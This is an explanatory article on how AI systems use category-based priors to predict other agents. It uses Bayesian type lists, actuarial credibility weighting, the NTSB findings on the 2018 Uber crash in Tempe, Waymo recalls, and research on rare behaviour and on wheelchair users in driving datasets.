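# Category-based priors when AI systems predict what other agents will do

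## How a type label becomes a prediction

A category-based prior is a set of expectations about a person, vehicle, machine or program, based on what kind of thing it is and formed before observing that particular one. People rely on such priors all day. For example, someone walking down a narrow corridor expects an approaching stranger to move over a little, because most people do. The stranger has given no sign yet, so the expectation comes entirely from the category "people in corridors". It is usually right, but it fails when the stranger is a porter pushing a heavy bed, a visitor who cannot see well, or someone who never gives way to anyone.

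An AI system that shares a road, a game or a conversation with others has to make the same kind of prediction. An *agent* here is anything whose behaviour the system predicts by treating it as goal-directed: a person, a vehicle, a robot or another AI system. The system puts the agent in a coarse category such as "bicycle", "human" or "minor", and that category is the agent's *type label*. The *category-based prior* is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the agent's goals or actions based on the label, before it uses evidence about this particular agent. *Individual evidence* is what the system observes of the agent itself: its past movements, choices or answers. An *atypical agent* is one whose goals or behaviour are rare within its assigned category, as those of the porter with the bed are among "people in corridors", though not among porters.

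Every agent belongs to many categories, and a prediction about it depends on which category's statistics are used. Statisticians call the chosen group the *reference class*. Automated assessment of a person from personal characteristics, usually by comparison with people who share them, is commonly called *profiling*. Psychologists study another way of predicting behaviour, *theory of mind*, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict what they will do from these. A system can combine the two approaches. If it lacks evidence about what a particular person wants, it may assume they want what people of that kind usually want.

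### The type-based method

The most explicit version of this reasoning comes from game theory. In 1967 John Harsanyi analysed games in which players lack information about one another, and gave each player probabilities over the possible "types" of the others. AI researchers later applied the idea to systems that must deal with unfamiliar partners. Albrecht and Stone (2018) explain in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that learning a model of a new agent from scratch can take many observations, and a system may get only a few. If the new agent behaves like one of several agents the system already has models for, the system only has to work out which one.

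The method starts with a list of types. Each type assigns a probability to every action the agent could take next, given everything that has happened so far. An expert can write the types by hand, or a program can learn them from earlier encounters or generate them from a description of the task. A type in this sense is narrower than a type label. The label "human" may correspond to a single type that stands for all humans or to many different types, and the designers' choice between these matters a good deal.

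Next, the system gives each type a prior probability, P(type), which is its share of belief before the agent has done anything. After each action the system revises these shares with Bayes' rule:

P(type | history) ∝ P(history | type) × P(type)

The left-hand side is the probability of the type given the record of the agent's actions. P(history | type) is the probability that an agent of that type would have produced this record. If the agent's type stays the same throughout, this is the product of the probabilities, under that type, of each observed action in turn. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The system calculates the right-hand side for every type, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

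To predict the next action, the system averages over the types and weights each by its current probability:

P(next action | history) = Σ P(next action | history, type) × P(type | history)

The AI system then uses that prediction to plan its own move. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) describes a planner that expands a tree of possible futures, weights each future by its current beliefs about the other agents' types, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

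Suppose people in a hospital corridor step aside for a delivery robot in 90% of encounters, and that they are of two types. Nine in ten are accommodating and step aside 98% of the time, while the rest are hurried and step aside 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90). The robot meets someone it will be able to recognise again, and this person does not step aside. Multiplying each type's share of people by its refusal rate gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for "accommodating" and 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082 for "hurried". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1, gives an 18% probability that the person is accommodating and an 82% probability that they are hurried. The predicted chance that this person steps aside next time drops from 90% to 0.18 × 98% + 0.82 × 18%, or about 32%. After a second refusal, it drops to about 18%.

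The robot needed so few observations because its list already contained a type that fitted. Albrecht and Stone describe this fast adaptation as a useful property of the method, and say a sufficiently similar type often works when the true one is missing. The starting probabilities matter most when there are few observations, but they can have a lasting effect, as Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments with game-playing agents. A plain list becomes impractical when behaviour varies by degree (more or less patient, say), because it needs a separate copy of a type for every degree. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone avoid this by keeping one copy of each type and re-estimating its adjustable settings as the agent acts.

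### Why the category helps

A system that ignores categories and predicts each agent only from that agent's own record does badly when the record is short. A person who has met the robot once and not stepped aside has a record of 0%, but one meeting is too little evidence to conclude that they never will. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a textbook chapter for insurance actuaries, discuss the same problem with motorists. In their example, the average driver has 0.2 accidents a year, and a driver picked at random has had three in the past five years, or 0.6 a year. A driver's record over a few years depends partly on luck, so the best forecast for this driver is most likely between 0.2 and 0.6.

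Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, predicted the batting averages of 18 major league baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times. One forecast repeated each player's average so far. The other moved each average about four-fifths of the way towards the mean of the 18 (on a transformed scale that evens out the random variation). The second forecast cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and was closer to the player's actual average in 15 of the 18 cases.

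Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris had included him because he was an unusually good hitter who would strain the method. He hit .400 in his first 45 attempts and went on to hit .346. The group-based forecast for him was .290, which was .056 too low, while his early average was .054 too high. Efron and Morris show that pulling forecasts towards the group average lowers the expected total error whatever the players' true abilities are. For a single extreme player, however, it can make the expected squared error up to 4.6 times as large as that of a forecast from his own record.

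Their remedy was to cap how far the forecast may move from a player's own record. With the cap, Clemente's forecast became .351, almost exactly right, and the worst-case figure of 4.6 fell to about 1.5. But the cap made Thurman Munson's forecast worse. Munson started at .178, the second-lowest average of the 18 players, and then hit .316 over the rest of the season, the second highest. The full pull had raised his forecast to .244, and the cap held it to .218. The cap keeps a forecast close to an unusual early record whether that record reflects real ability, as Clemente's largely did, or only a poor start, as Munson's did. The evidence of Clemente's ability was his performance in other years, which the formula did not use.

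### How much one agent's record should count

Actuaries have a rule for striking the compromise, which Hans Bühlmann published in 1967. The prediction is a weighted average of the agent's own record and the category's average:

prediction = w × (agent's own average) + (1 − w) × (category average), where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of this agent. The constant k is how much one agent's behaviour varies from occasion to occasion around its long-run average, divided by how much those averages vary between agents in the category. With no observations, w is zero and the prediction comes entirely from the category. As observations accumulate, w approaches one.

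An example in Philbrick's *An Examination of Credibility Concepts* shows why this ratio is the one that matters. Four marksmen each aim at a different point on a target. One of them, whose identity is hidden, fires a single shot, and the task is to guess where that person's next shot will land. Before the first shot, the best guess is the centre of the four aiming points. If the marksmen are steady, their shots form tight clusters, and one shot nearly identifies who fired it. If they are erratic, the clusters overlap, and one shot reveals little. Moving the aiming points further apart also makes a single shot more informative. One observation of an individual is therefore most informative when each member of the category behaves consistently and the members differ widely from one another, which are the conditions that make k small.

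Suppose the hospital robot uses the weighting rule instead of a list of types. People step aside 90% of the time, but one person has failed to do so five times out of five. Whether the robot should expect this person to move depends on k. If k is 20, the personal record gets a weight of 5/25, or 0.2, and the prediction is 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 90% = 72%, so the robot should still expect the person to move. If k is 2, the weight is 5/7 and the prediction is 2/7 × 90%, or about 26%, so the robot should plan to go round.

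The difference is how alike the people in the corridor are. An action that a category performs 90% of the time has a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and Mahler and Dean prove that total variance is always the exact sum of a within-agent part and a between-agent part. From this, one can work out that a k of 20 fits a corridor where people's personal rates of stepping aside have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around 90%, while a k of 2 fits a standard deviation of about 17 points.

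If every person steps aside on a random 90% of occasions, there is no variation between people and k is infinite. Five refusals in a row are then a one-in-100,000 coincidence that should not change the forecast. If instead nine people in ten always step aside and the tenth never does, k is zero, and one refusal is enough to identify someone who never steps aside. A designer who knows only that "people step aside 90% of the time" cannot tell which case applies, and so cannot know how the robot should react to a refusal. The designer also needs to estimate the spread within the category, which requires data on many individuals, each observed more than once.

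The table gives the predicted chance that the person steps aside next time, after refusing every time so far. The last column uses the two types from earlier, accommodating and hurried.

| Refusals so far | Weighting rule, k = 20 | Weighting rule, k = 2 | Two-type list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 60% | 32% |
| 2 | 82% | 45% | 18% |
| 5 | 72% | 26% | 18% |
| 20 | 45% | 8% | 18% |

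The weighting rule is closely related to the type-based method. Mahler and Dean describe it as the best straight-line approximation to the full Bayesian answer, and one of their examples allows a comparison. A bag holds 60 four-sided dice, 30 six-sided and 10 eight-sided. A friend draws one, rolls a 5, and will roll the same die again. The average roll across the bag is 3, k is about 4.8, and the weighting rule raises the forecast for the next roll to 3.35. Bayes' rule over the three types gives 3.7, because it rules out the four-sided dice, which cannot roll a 5. The weighting rule cannot rule out a type because it uses only averages and spreads.

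The straight line is sometimes the safer choice, as the bottom row of the table shows. If the person never steps aside, the prediction with k = 2 keeps falling towards zero, while the prediction from the two-type list stops at 18% because neither type steps aside less often than that. Philbrick notes the same contrast for marksmen whose clusters lie far apart. The weighting rule predicts that the next shot will land where the last one did, while the full Bayesian calculation predicts the centre of the nearest known cluster. The Bayesian prediction is better if the list of marksmen is complete.

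Mahler and Dean attach several conditions to the rule, and two of them are easy to break outside insurance. The agent's habits must not shift over time, which excludes any agent that adapts to the system predicting it. The observations must also all come from the agent being predicted. A robot breaks this condition if it confuses two porters in the same uniform and applies one porter's record to the other.

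### Four ways to fail

A prediction that starts from a type label can go wrong at several points, and each calls for a different repair.

The simplest failure is a *wrong label*. The system puts the agent in the wrong category, so even an accurate prior for that category describes something else. For example, a corridor robot that mistakes a patient in a wheelchair for parked equipment will expect the patient to stay still. If the patient moves, that is individual evidence against the label, but it helps only if the system can revise the label in response.

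*False uniformity* means treating the members of a category as more alike than they are. In the weighting rule, k is then too large. The mistake is hard to spot because the category average can still be correct. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* notes that policyholders in the same risk class are similar but not identical, and have different expected losses, so an insurer may adjust the class rate using a policyholder's own history. A robot that uses k = 20 in a corridor where 2 is right will still give a 72% chance of stepping aside to someone whose record supports 26%. Its overall accuracy may hardly suffer, because most people are typical and the errors fall on the few who are not.

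With *unused evidence*, the system has observed the agent but discards the observations or gives them less weight than its own model of the category would justify, so the effective n is too small. A robot that starts over at every meeting makes the same 90% prediction after the fifth refusal as before the first. This can be an unintended result of how software stores its records. One example is the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Whenever its software changed the person's label, it dropped their past positions from its path prediction.

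A *missing type* is a kind of agent that the system's list of possibilities leaves out. More evidence cannot correct the omission, because leaving a type off the list is the same as giving it a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by the probability of the observed history, so the type's probability stays at zero after every update. The probabilities of the listed types must still add up to one. If the agent is of the missing type, the system therefore divides its belief among types that are all false, and it can become almost certain of the one that fits the observations best.

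The method's main guarantee, proved by Albrecht and colleagues, is therefore that a system's predictions eventually become correct if the other agent keeps one fixed type, that type is on the list, and every type on the list starts with a probability above zero. Statisticians call the advice not to assign zero probability to anything that might be true Cromwell's rule. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley would leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because people who gave it none would not change their minds even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

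A positive prior is not quite enough, because a type's probability can still fall to zero later. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a list with two types, one that always plays action A and one that always plays B, and an agent that switches between the two actions at random. Once the agent has played each action, both types have a probability of zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the system can no longer make a prediction. The list had no type that plays both actions. Adding up the probabilities of past actions, instead of multiplying them, solves this case because both types keep a positive probability. But Albrecht and colleagues show that the additive version can settle on wrong beliefs about an agent that never changes. If the agent always plays A, and the list contains the correct type and one that plays A or B at random, the system ends up giving the random type a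 probability of one third.

The hospital robot with two types has a milder version of this problem when it meets someone who never steps aside. After 20 refusals it assigns nearly all probability to the person being hurried, and it keeps predicting an 18% chance of a clear path however many more refusals follow. Suppose its designers had added a third type that never steps aside, with a prior of one in a thousand. This would have made almost no difference for the first dozen refusals. After 24 refusals the new type would be the most likely explanation of the person's behaviour, and after 40 the predicted chance of the person stepping aside would be below 1%.

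## The self-driving car that assigned goals by object class

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. It was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

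The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's predictions from the car's recorded data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software worked, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the agency's conclusions about the cause.

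### From class to goal

The car sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. From these readings the software put each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The class was a type label, and the software used it to decide what the object was trying to do:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane generally got the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic.
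- An "other" object got no goal. The software treated its current position as fixed and did not count it as an obstacle unless that position was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either. The software could still predict that the person would cross, based on their observed speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

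The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its recorded positions) to generate several possible paths, which it updated with each new position. The design therefore used evidence about the individual object, but whenever the object's class changed, the software ignored all positions recorded under the old class. In terms of the actuaries' weighting rule, the number of observations went back to zero, and the prediction came from the category alone.

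Accounts differ on whether the software could recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it could not. The NTSB's analysis states that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The confusion is understandable, because the same analysis also gives the lack of a crosswalk as a reason the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

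### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the NTSB's timeline. The last column applies the four ways to fail.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way | Wrong label |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stays still | Wrong label; unused evidence, because the software treated her as a new object |
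| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | Wrong label; unused evidence, because the class had changed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moves along the lane to the car's left | Wrong label |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane | Wrong label; unused evidence at each switch |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | Wrong label; unused evidence |
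| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moves along the left lane | Wrong label; false uniformity, because not every bicycle in a lane is following it |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Wrong label; unused evidence |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | Wrong label, but the software now recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | As before | No new prediction error; the car sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

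The missing-type failure applies to every row, because none of the classes came with the goal of crossing the road at that spot. Uber's staff knew that people crossed there. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, a situation their training covered.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the car always predicted that Herzberg would either stand still or move along the lane beside it. Neither would have put her in its way, so it did not slow down for her. It travelled about 80 metres while she walked from the left-turn lanes into the left through lane and on to the edge of the car's lane, and these movements were good evidence of where she was going.

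The loss of tracking history explains only part of the failure. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the software classified the pedestrian as "other" and predicted that she would stay still, because it gave "other" objects no goal and a fixed position. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle and built up a new tracking history, yet it kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given the typical goal of a bicycle more weight than her observed sideways movement, although the NTSB cautions that the prediction process involved many more factors than its timeline records.

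The assumption that "other" objects stay still also affected how the car responded. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, so the plan directed the car towards where she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds, the car could no longer steer around her.

A stable, correct label might have been enough to prevent this, even without a goal of crossing. The software could predict a crossing from a person's observed velocity if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, so it never used the only part of its design that could have predicted her crossing.

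### Why the car did not stop in time

The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, rather than the prediction software. Records from a video service showed a television programme streaming to her account for the whole drive. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this.

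According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg entered the left through lane. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds, up to about 2 seconds before impact, would have stopped the car before it reached her. The software recognised an emergency roughly 0.8 seconds after that last chance to stop.

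Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, without trying to minimise the force of the impact.

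The software also capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it rise by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, but the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have braked fully before the collision. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the actual impact, and the car would have missed her in 17 of the 20 because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her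 at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested an ordinary XC90 on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

The NTSB listed several contributing factors. Uber had poor procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators badly and did too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages. Herzberg crossed the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

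The NTSB argued that developers must expect prediction errors in an experimental system and protect people with other layers of safety. There is a good case for this view, because an attentive operator or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have prevented the death or made the impact much less severe, despite the false predictions. But correct predictions would probably also have been enough, without either safeguard.

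### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, its software no longer discarded an object's past positions when the object's class changed. It used all of them, along with the class, to predict the object's path. Uber also added crossing away from a crosswalk to a pedestrian's possible goals, which filled in the missing type.

Uber also changed how the car responded to a prediction. It removed the one-second suppression, allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second squared each second, which cut the time to reach maximum deceleration from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

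Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The NTSB reports that Uber found the new version would have classified Herzberg correctly from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. According to Uber, this would have prevented the crash.

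The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case it had studied closely, and the new version contained other changes besides the two to path prediction. It recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, which keeping her past positions would not by itself explain. The simulation therefore does not show what the new prediction rule would have done if the software had gone on switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", which is when keeping past positions matters most.

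Uber had suppressed braking because of false alarms, and it reported no increase in them after the changes. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### A towed truck in Phoenix

A prediction can also be wrong when the label is right. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A driverless Waymo robotaxi approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

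Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes the problem to the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle. They were turned well to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow in its tracks. Waymo's software could mispredict the pickup's motion in this situation. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) also attributes the problem to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

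Neither document mentions an error in recognising the pickup as a vehicle or gives the path that the software predicted. One plausible explanation is that the software predicted the pickup would move as vehicles usually do, roughly in line with its body or wheels, or directly behind the truck towing it. If so, the failure was false uniformity, because the software treated an unusual vehicle as a typical one. If the software had no model of a vehicle being towed out of line, the failure was a missing type.

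In Tempe, the software's changing labels hid the evidence of Herzberg's movement. In Phoenix, the pickup kept its odd position long enough for two cars to encounter it several minutes apart, and nothing in Waymo's description suggests that changing labels were involved. It is therefore not clear that keeping an object's history when its class changes, as Uber later did, would have helped in Phoenix. The software also needed a model that could interpret what it observed.

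Waymo described such encounters as exceptionally rare, and this was probably true of any one trip. But the 444 vehicles in the recall all ran software with the same weakness, and two of them met the same truck. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may well avoid the first one's mistake. The chance of a second collision is therefore much higher than the rarity suggests. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, but its filing does not explain how the new software predicts the motion of towed vehicles.

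*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a more recent problem. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In that situation, a car has to predict where the officer will walk and also recognise that this person, unlike most people on the road, is entitled to direct traffic.

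### Rare behaviour in learned predictors

Uber's software used an explicit rule to link each class to a goal. Most current research instead uses neural networks that learn to predict movement from recordings of real traffic. A typical network uses a map and the recent positions of nearby road users to predict several possible paths, with a probability for each. Its category-based prior comes from the recordings, so it can learn that pedestrians sometimes cross away from crosswalks only if the recordings include enough examples.

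Researchers call this the long-tail problem, because traffic data contain a few very common behaviours and many rare ones. *AMD* (2025), which proposes a training method for rare cases, says that predictors usually perform well on common behaviour and poorly on rare behaviour, and that attempts to improve predictions of rare behaviour often make predictions of common behaviour worse. When that happens, a developer who looks only at average accuracy has a reason not to make the change.

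One way around this trade-off is to create more examples of the rare cases. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a method that finds road users whose paths an existing network predicts badly, generates more traffic scenes based on them, and trains the network on those scenes. The method halved the rate of extreme prediction errors in a network called QCNet and improved its overall accuracy. A naive version brought only modest gains, so the choice of what to generate appears to matter.

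*SAIL* (2026) also reports better predictions in rare and dangerous situations without a loss of overall accuracy, but it describes long-tail prediction as "insufficiently explored". Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as rare. *SAIL* uses several criteria, including prediction error and collision risk. Researchers can use these to identify unusual paths in the data, but not kinds of road user that nobody recorded.

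Whole classes can also be rare. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) adds a fallback based on explicit logic to existing neural predictors, with a gate that controls when it is used. When the gate was active, predictions improved most for buses, cyclists and pedestrians, which appear less often in the data than ordinary vehicles. For ordinary vehicles, the fallback helped about as often as it hurt. The paper attributes this to training data that consist mostly of vehicles, which leaves the networks least reliable for the other classes. If the networks are already weak on pedestrians in general, the data contain even fewer examples of pedestrians who move unusually.

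The label "pedestrian" also covers people with different habits. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* describes an augmented-reality study, led by researchers at Glasgow and at KAIST in South Korea, that compared how runners and walkers cross roads. Runners took more risks, often spending less time assessing the traffic and sometimes running ahead of oncoming cars. A predictor that treats every pedestrian as a walker would be wrong about many runners, although it could correct itself quickly if it gave enough weight to their speed. Designers could also rely less on a single typical path. Some robots widen their predictions after a person behaves unexpectedly, and some safety rules are based only on certain assumed limits to road users' behaviour.

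### Wheelchair users

Wheelchair users are a good test of whether these improvements work for atypical people, and disability researchers raised the issue before the Tempe crash. Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend with cerebral palsy who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, looking over his shoulder. He moves faster than most pedestrians, and his path can look erratic. Well-meaning strangers sometimes grab his chair at intersections, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus warned that automated vehicles would misinterpret his movements too, because developers often remove outliers from their data, and those outliers are likely to include people with disabilities.

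*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) recounts a test in which a researcher showed a model images of a friend who propelled herself backwards in a wheelchair. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the intersection, which would have meant hitting her. Moura presents this as anecdotal evidence and does not identify the model or say how often it made the mistake. The story shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is in cars now on the road.

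Public data make that hard to find out. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that the major driving datasets, including those from Waymo and nuScenes, do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from other pedestrians. A researcher can calculate a predictor's average error for all pedestrians in these datasets, but not for wheelchair users separately, and the average can conceal a large difference. About 1% of people worldwide use a wheelchair. If wheelchair users made up 1% of the pedestrians in a dataset, and a predictor's error were three times as large for them as for everyone else, the average error would be only 2% higher than the error for everyone else.

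Liu and colleagues built a dataset to fill part of this gap. They filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, and labelled more than 28,000 images with nine categories. The categories distinguish, for example, a person in a wheelchair from a person pushing an empty one, and someone walking with a walker from someone resting on it. Such distinctions matter for prediction because people in different categories are likely to do different things next.

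Seven object detectors, all trained on the new images, then had to find and classify the people in a separate set. The best scored 49.5 out of 100 on a standard measure that rewards correct labels and accurate outlines. Because the measure is strict about outlines, this score does not mean that the detector missed half the people. The highest score on a version that accepts a looser fit was 73.9. All the volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids, so the recordings may not show how experienced users move. The study tested only detection and tracking, not prediction of where people would go.

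Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, distinguish between kinds of wheelchair. They note that existing mobility-aid datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, although wheelchairs differ in shape, appearance and how they are propelled. Their 467 test images are meant to help vehicles accommodate different wheelchairs. Image classifiers trained on other pictures did well on the clear images but worse on heavily blurred ones. Better labels could eventually help a car predict movement, since a powered chair and one that its user pushes by hand may accelerate and turn differently, but this cannot be tested with still images.

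As of December 2026, researchers have methods that improve predictions for rare movements, and they have begun to build datasets that identify people with mobility aids. They still need a test that combines the two, with recordings of real wheelchair users in traffic and a separate measure of how well a system predicts their paths.

Collecting those recordings also carries risks. Moura supports better representation of disabled people in driving data but points out that they already face excessive surveillance, and that detailed records of their disabilities could expose them to discrimination. Moura also opposes using synthetic data as a substitute for better data about disabled people, which is a problem for methods that generate extra training scenes. A generator can vary rare movements that are already in its data, but if no one has recorded a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair,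 it has little data for generating that movement.

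## Game-playing agents that choose from a fixed list of partner types

In a simulated game, researchers can program the other player, so they know its true type and can check a system's inferences about it, which they can't do with a real pedestrian's intentions. Much of the early work on category-based priors therefore used games, and much of it dealt with *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), the usual assumptions are that the agent has not coordinated with its partners beforehand, cannot control them, and can expect them to behave cooperatively.

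Suppose an agent and its partner share a kitchen. In each round, each of them either cooks or serves, and the team earns a point only if they choose different jobs. The agent has a list of three partner types. A "cook" cooks in 90% of rounds, a "server" in 10%, and an "improviser" in 60%, chosen at random. If the agent starts by treating the three types as equally likely, it predicts a 53% chance that its partner will cook, so it serves. If the partner does cook, Bayes' rule raises the prediction for the next round to 74%. Serving again would then earn 0.74 points on average, compared with 0.26 for cooking.

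This agent looks one round ahead. The planner that Albrecht and colleagues describe looks further ahead and takes into account how each possible action would change its later beliefs. It may therefore give up some points now if the response is likely to reveal the partner's type. The calculation assumes that the partner's true type is on the list.

### How much the prior matters

*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) used 78 repeated games to test whether starting probabilities matter only briefly, as one might expect because beliefs can change quickly after a few observations. Each game had two players with two actions each, and each player ranked the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The players agreed on the best outcome in 21 games and disagreed in 57.

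The agent always received a list containing the partner's true type and nine randomly generated ones. Some types tried to lead or follow the other player towards a particular sequence of moves, and some of these punished deviations. Others were decision trees that reacted to the other player's last three actions, and the rest were small neural networks that could also act at random. The partner was either one of these generated types, playing for 100 rounds, or one of two learning programs that modelled the agent's behaviour over 10,000 rounds.

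The study compared ten priors. One gave every type the same probability, and another put nearly all the probability on a random half of the list. The other eight depended on payoffs. The "utility" prior, for example, made each type's probability proportional to the tenth power of the points the agent could expect if it played as well as possible against that type for the first few rounds. A type worth 20 points therefore started with about 18 times the probability of a type worth 15.

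The agent often identified its partner within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20, yet the choice of prior affected its payoffs thousands of rounds later. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors led to different opening moves. The agent and its partner then adapted to each other, and could settle into a pattern that continued even after the agent's beliefs became correct. The lasting differences were modest, at most about 0.2 points on the scale from 1 to 4 in the three examples plotted in the longer 2016 article.

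Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because the agent could see the benefit of steering the game out of a poor pattern. But it sometimes increased the effect, because two types may differ only in what they do several rounds later. An agent that looks one round ahead then makes the same opening move whichever type it expects, while an agent that looks further ahead may not.

The utility prior consistently raised the agent's own payoffs compared with equal probabilities, and a prior based on the partner's payoffs raised the partner's. The random prior had no consistent effect, so concentrating belief on fewer types was not enough to explain the gains. The utility prior was also not more accurate, since profitable partners were no more common than others. It worked because an agent that expected a profitable partner made opening moves suited to one, and an adaptive partner could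 respond by behaving like one. When the expectation was wrong, the agent soon found out, because the true type was always on its list. The experiment therefore supports optimistic priors only where mistakes do little harm and the list is complete.

### When beliefs become correct

If the list is complete and the partner's type is fixed, the agent's predictions eventually become correct, but the agent may never learn which type it faces. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two types that both cooperate as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, one type has a 10% chance of switching permanently to defection, and the other has a 50% chance. After the switch, both types always defect, so the agent can predict the partner's actions correctly but can't use them to tell which type it is.

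Partners that change type are harder to model. The additive version of the update can recover how often the partner uses each type, but the proof requires that the types eventually choose different actions from one another and stop acting at random. Albrecht and colleagues therefore advise designers to list types whose behavior clearly differs, which also reduces computation.

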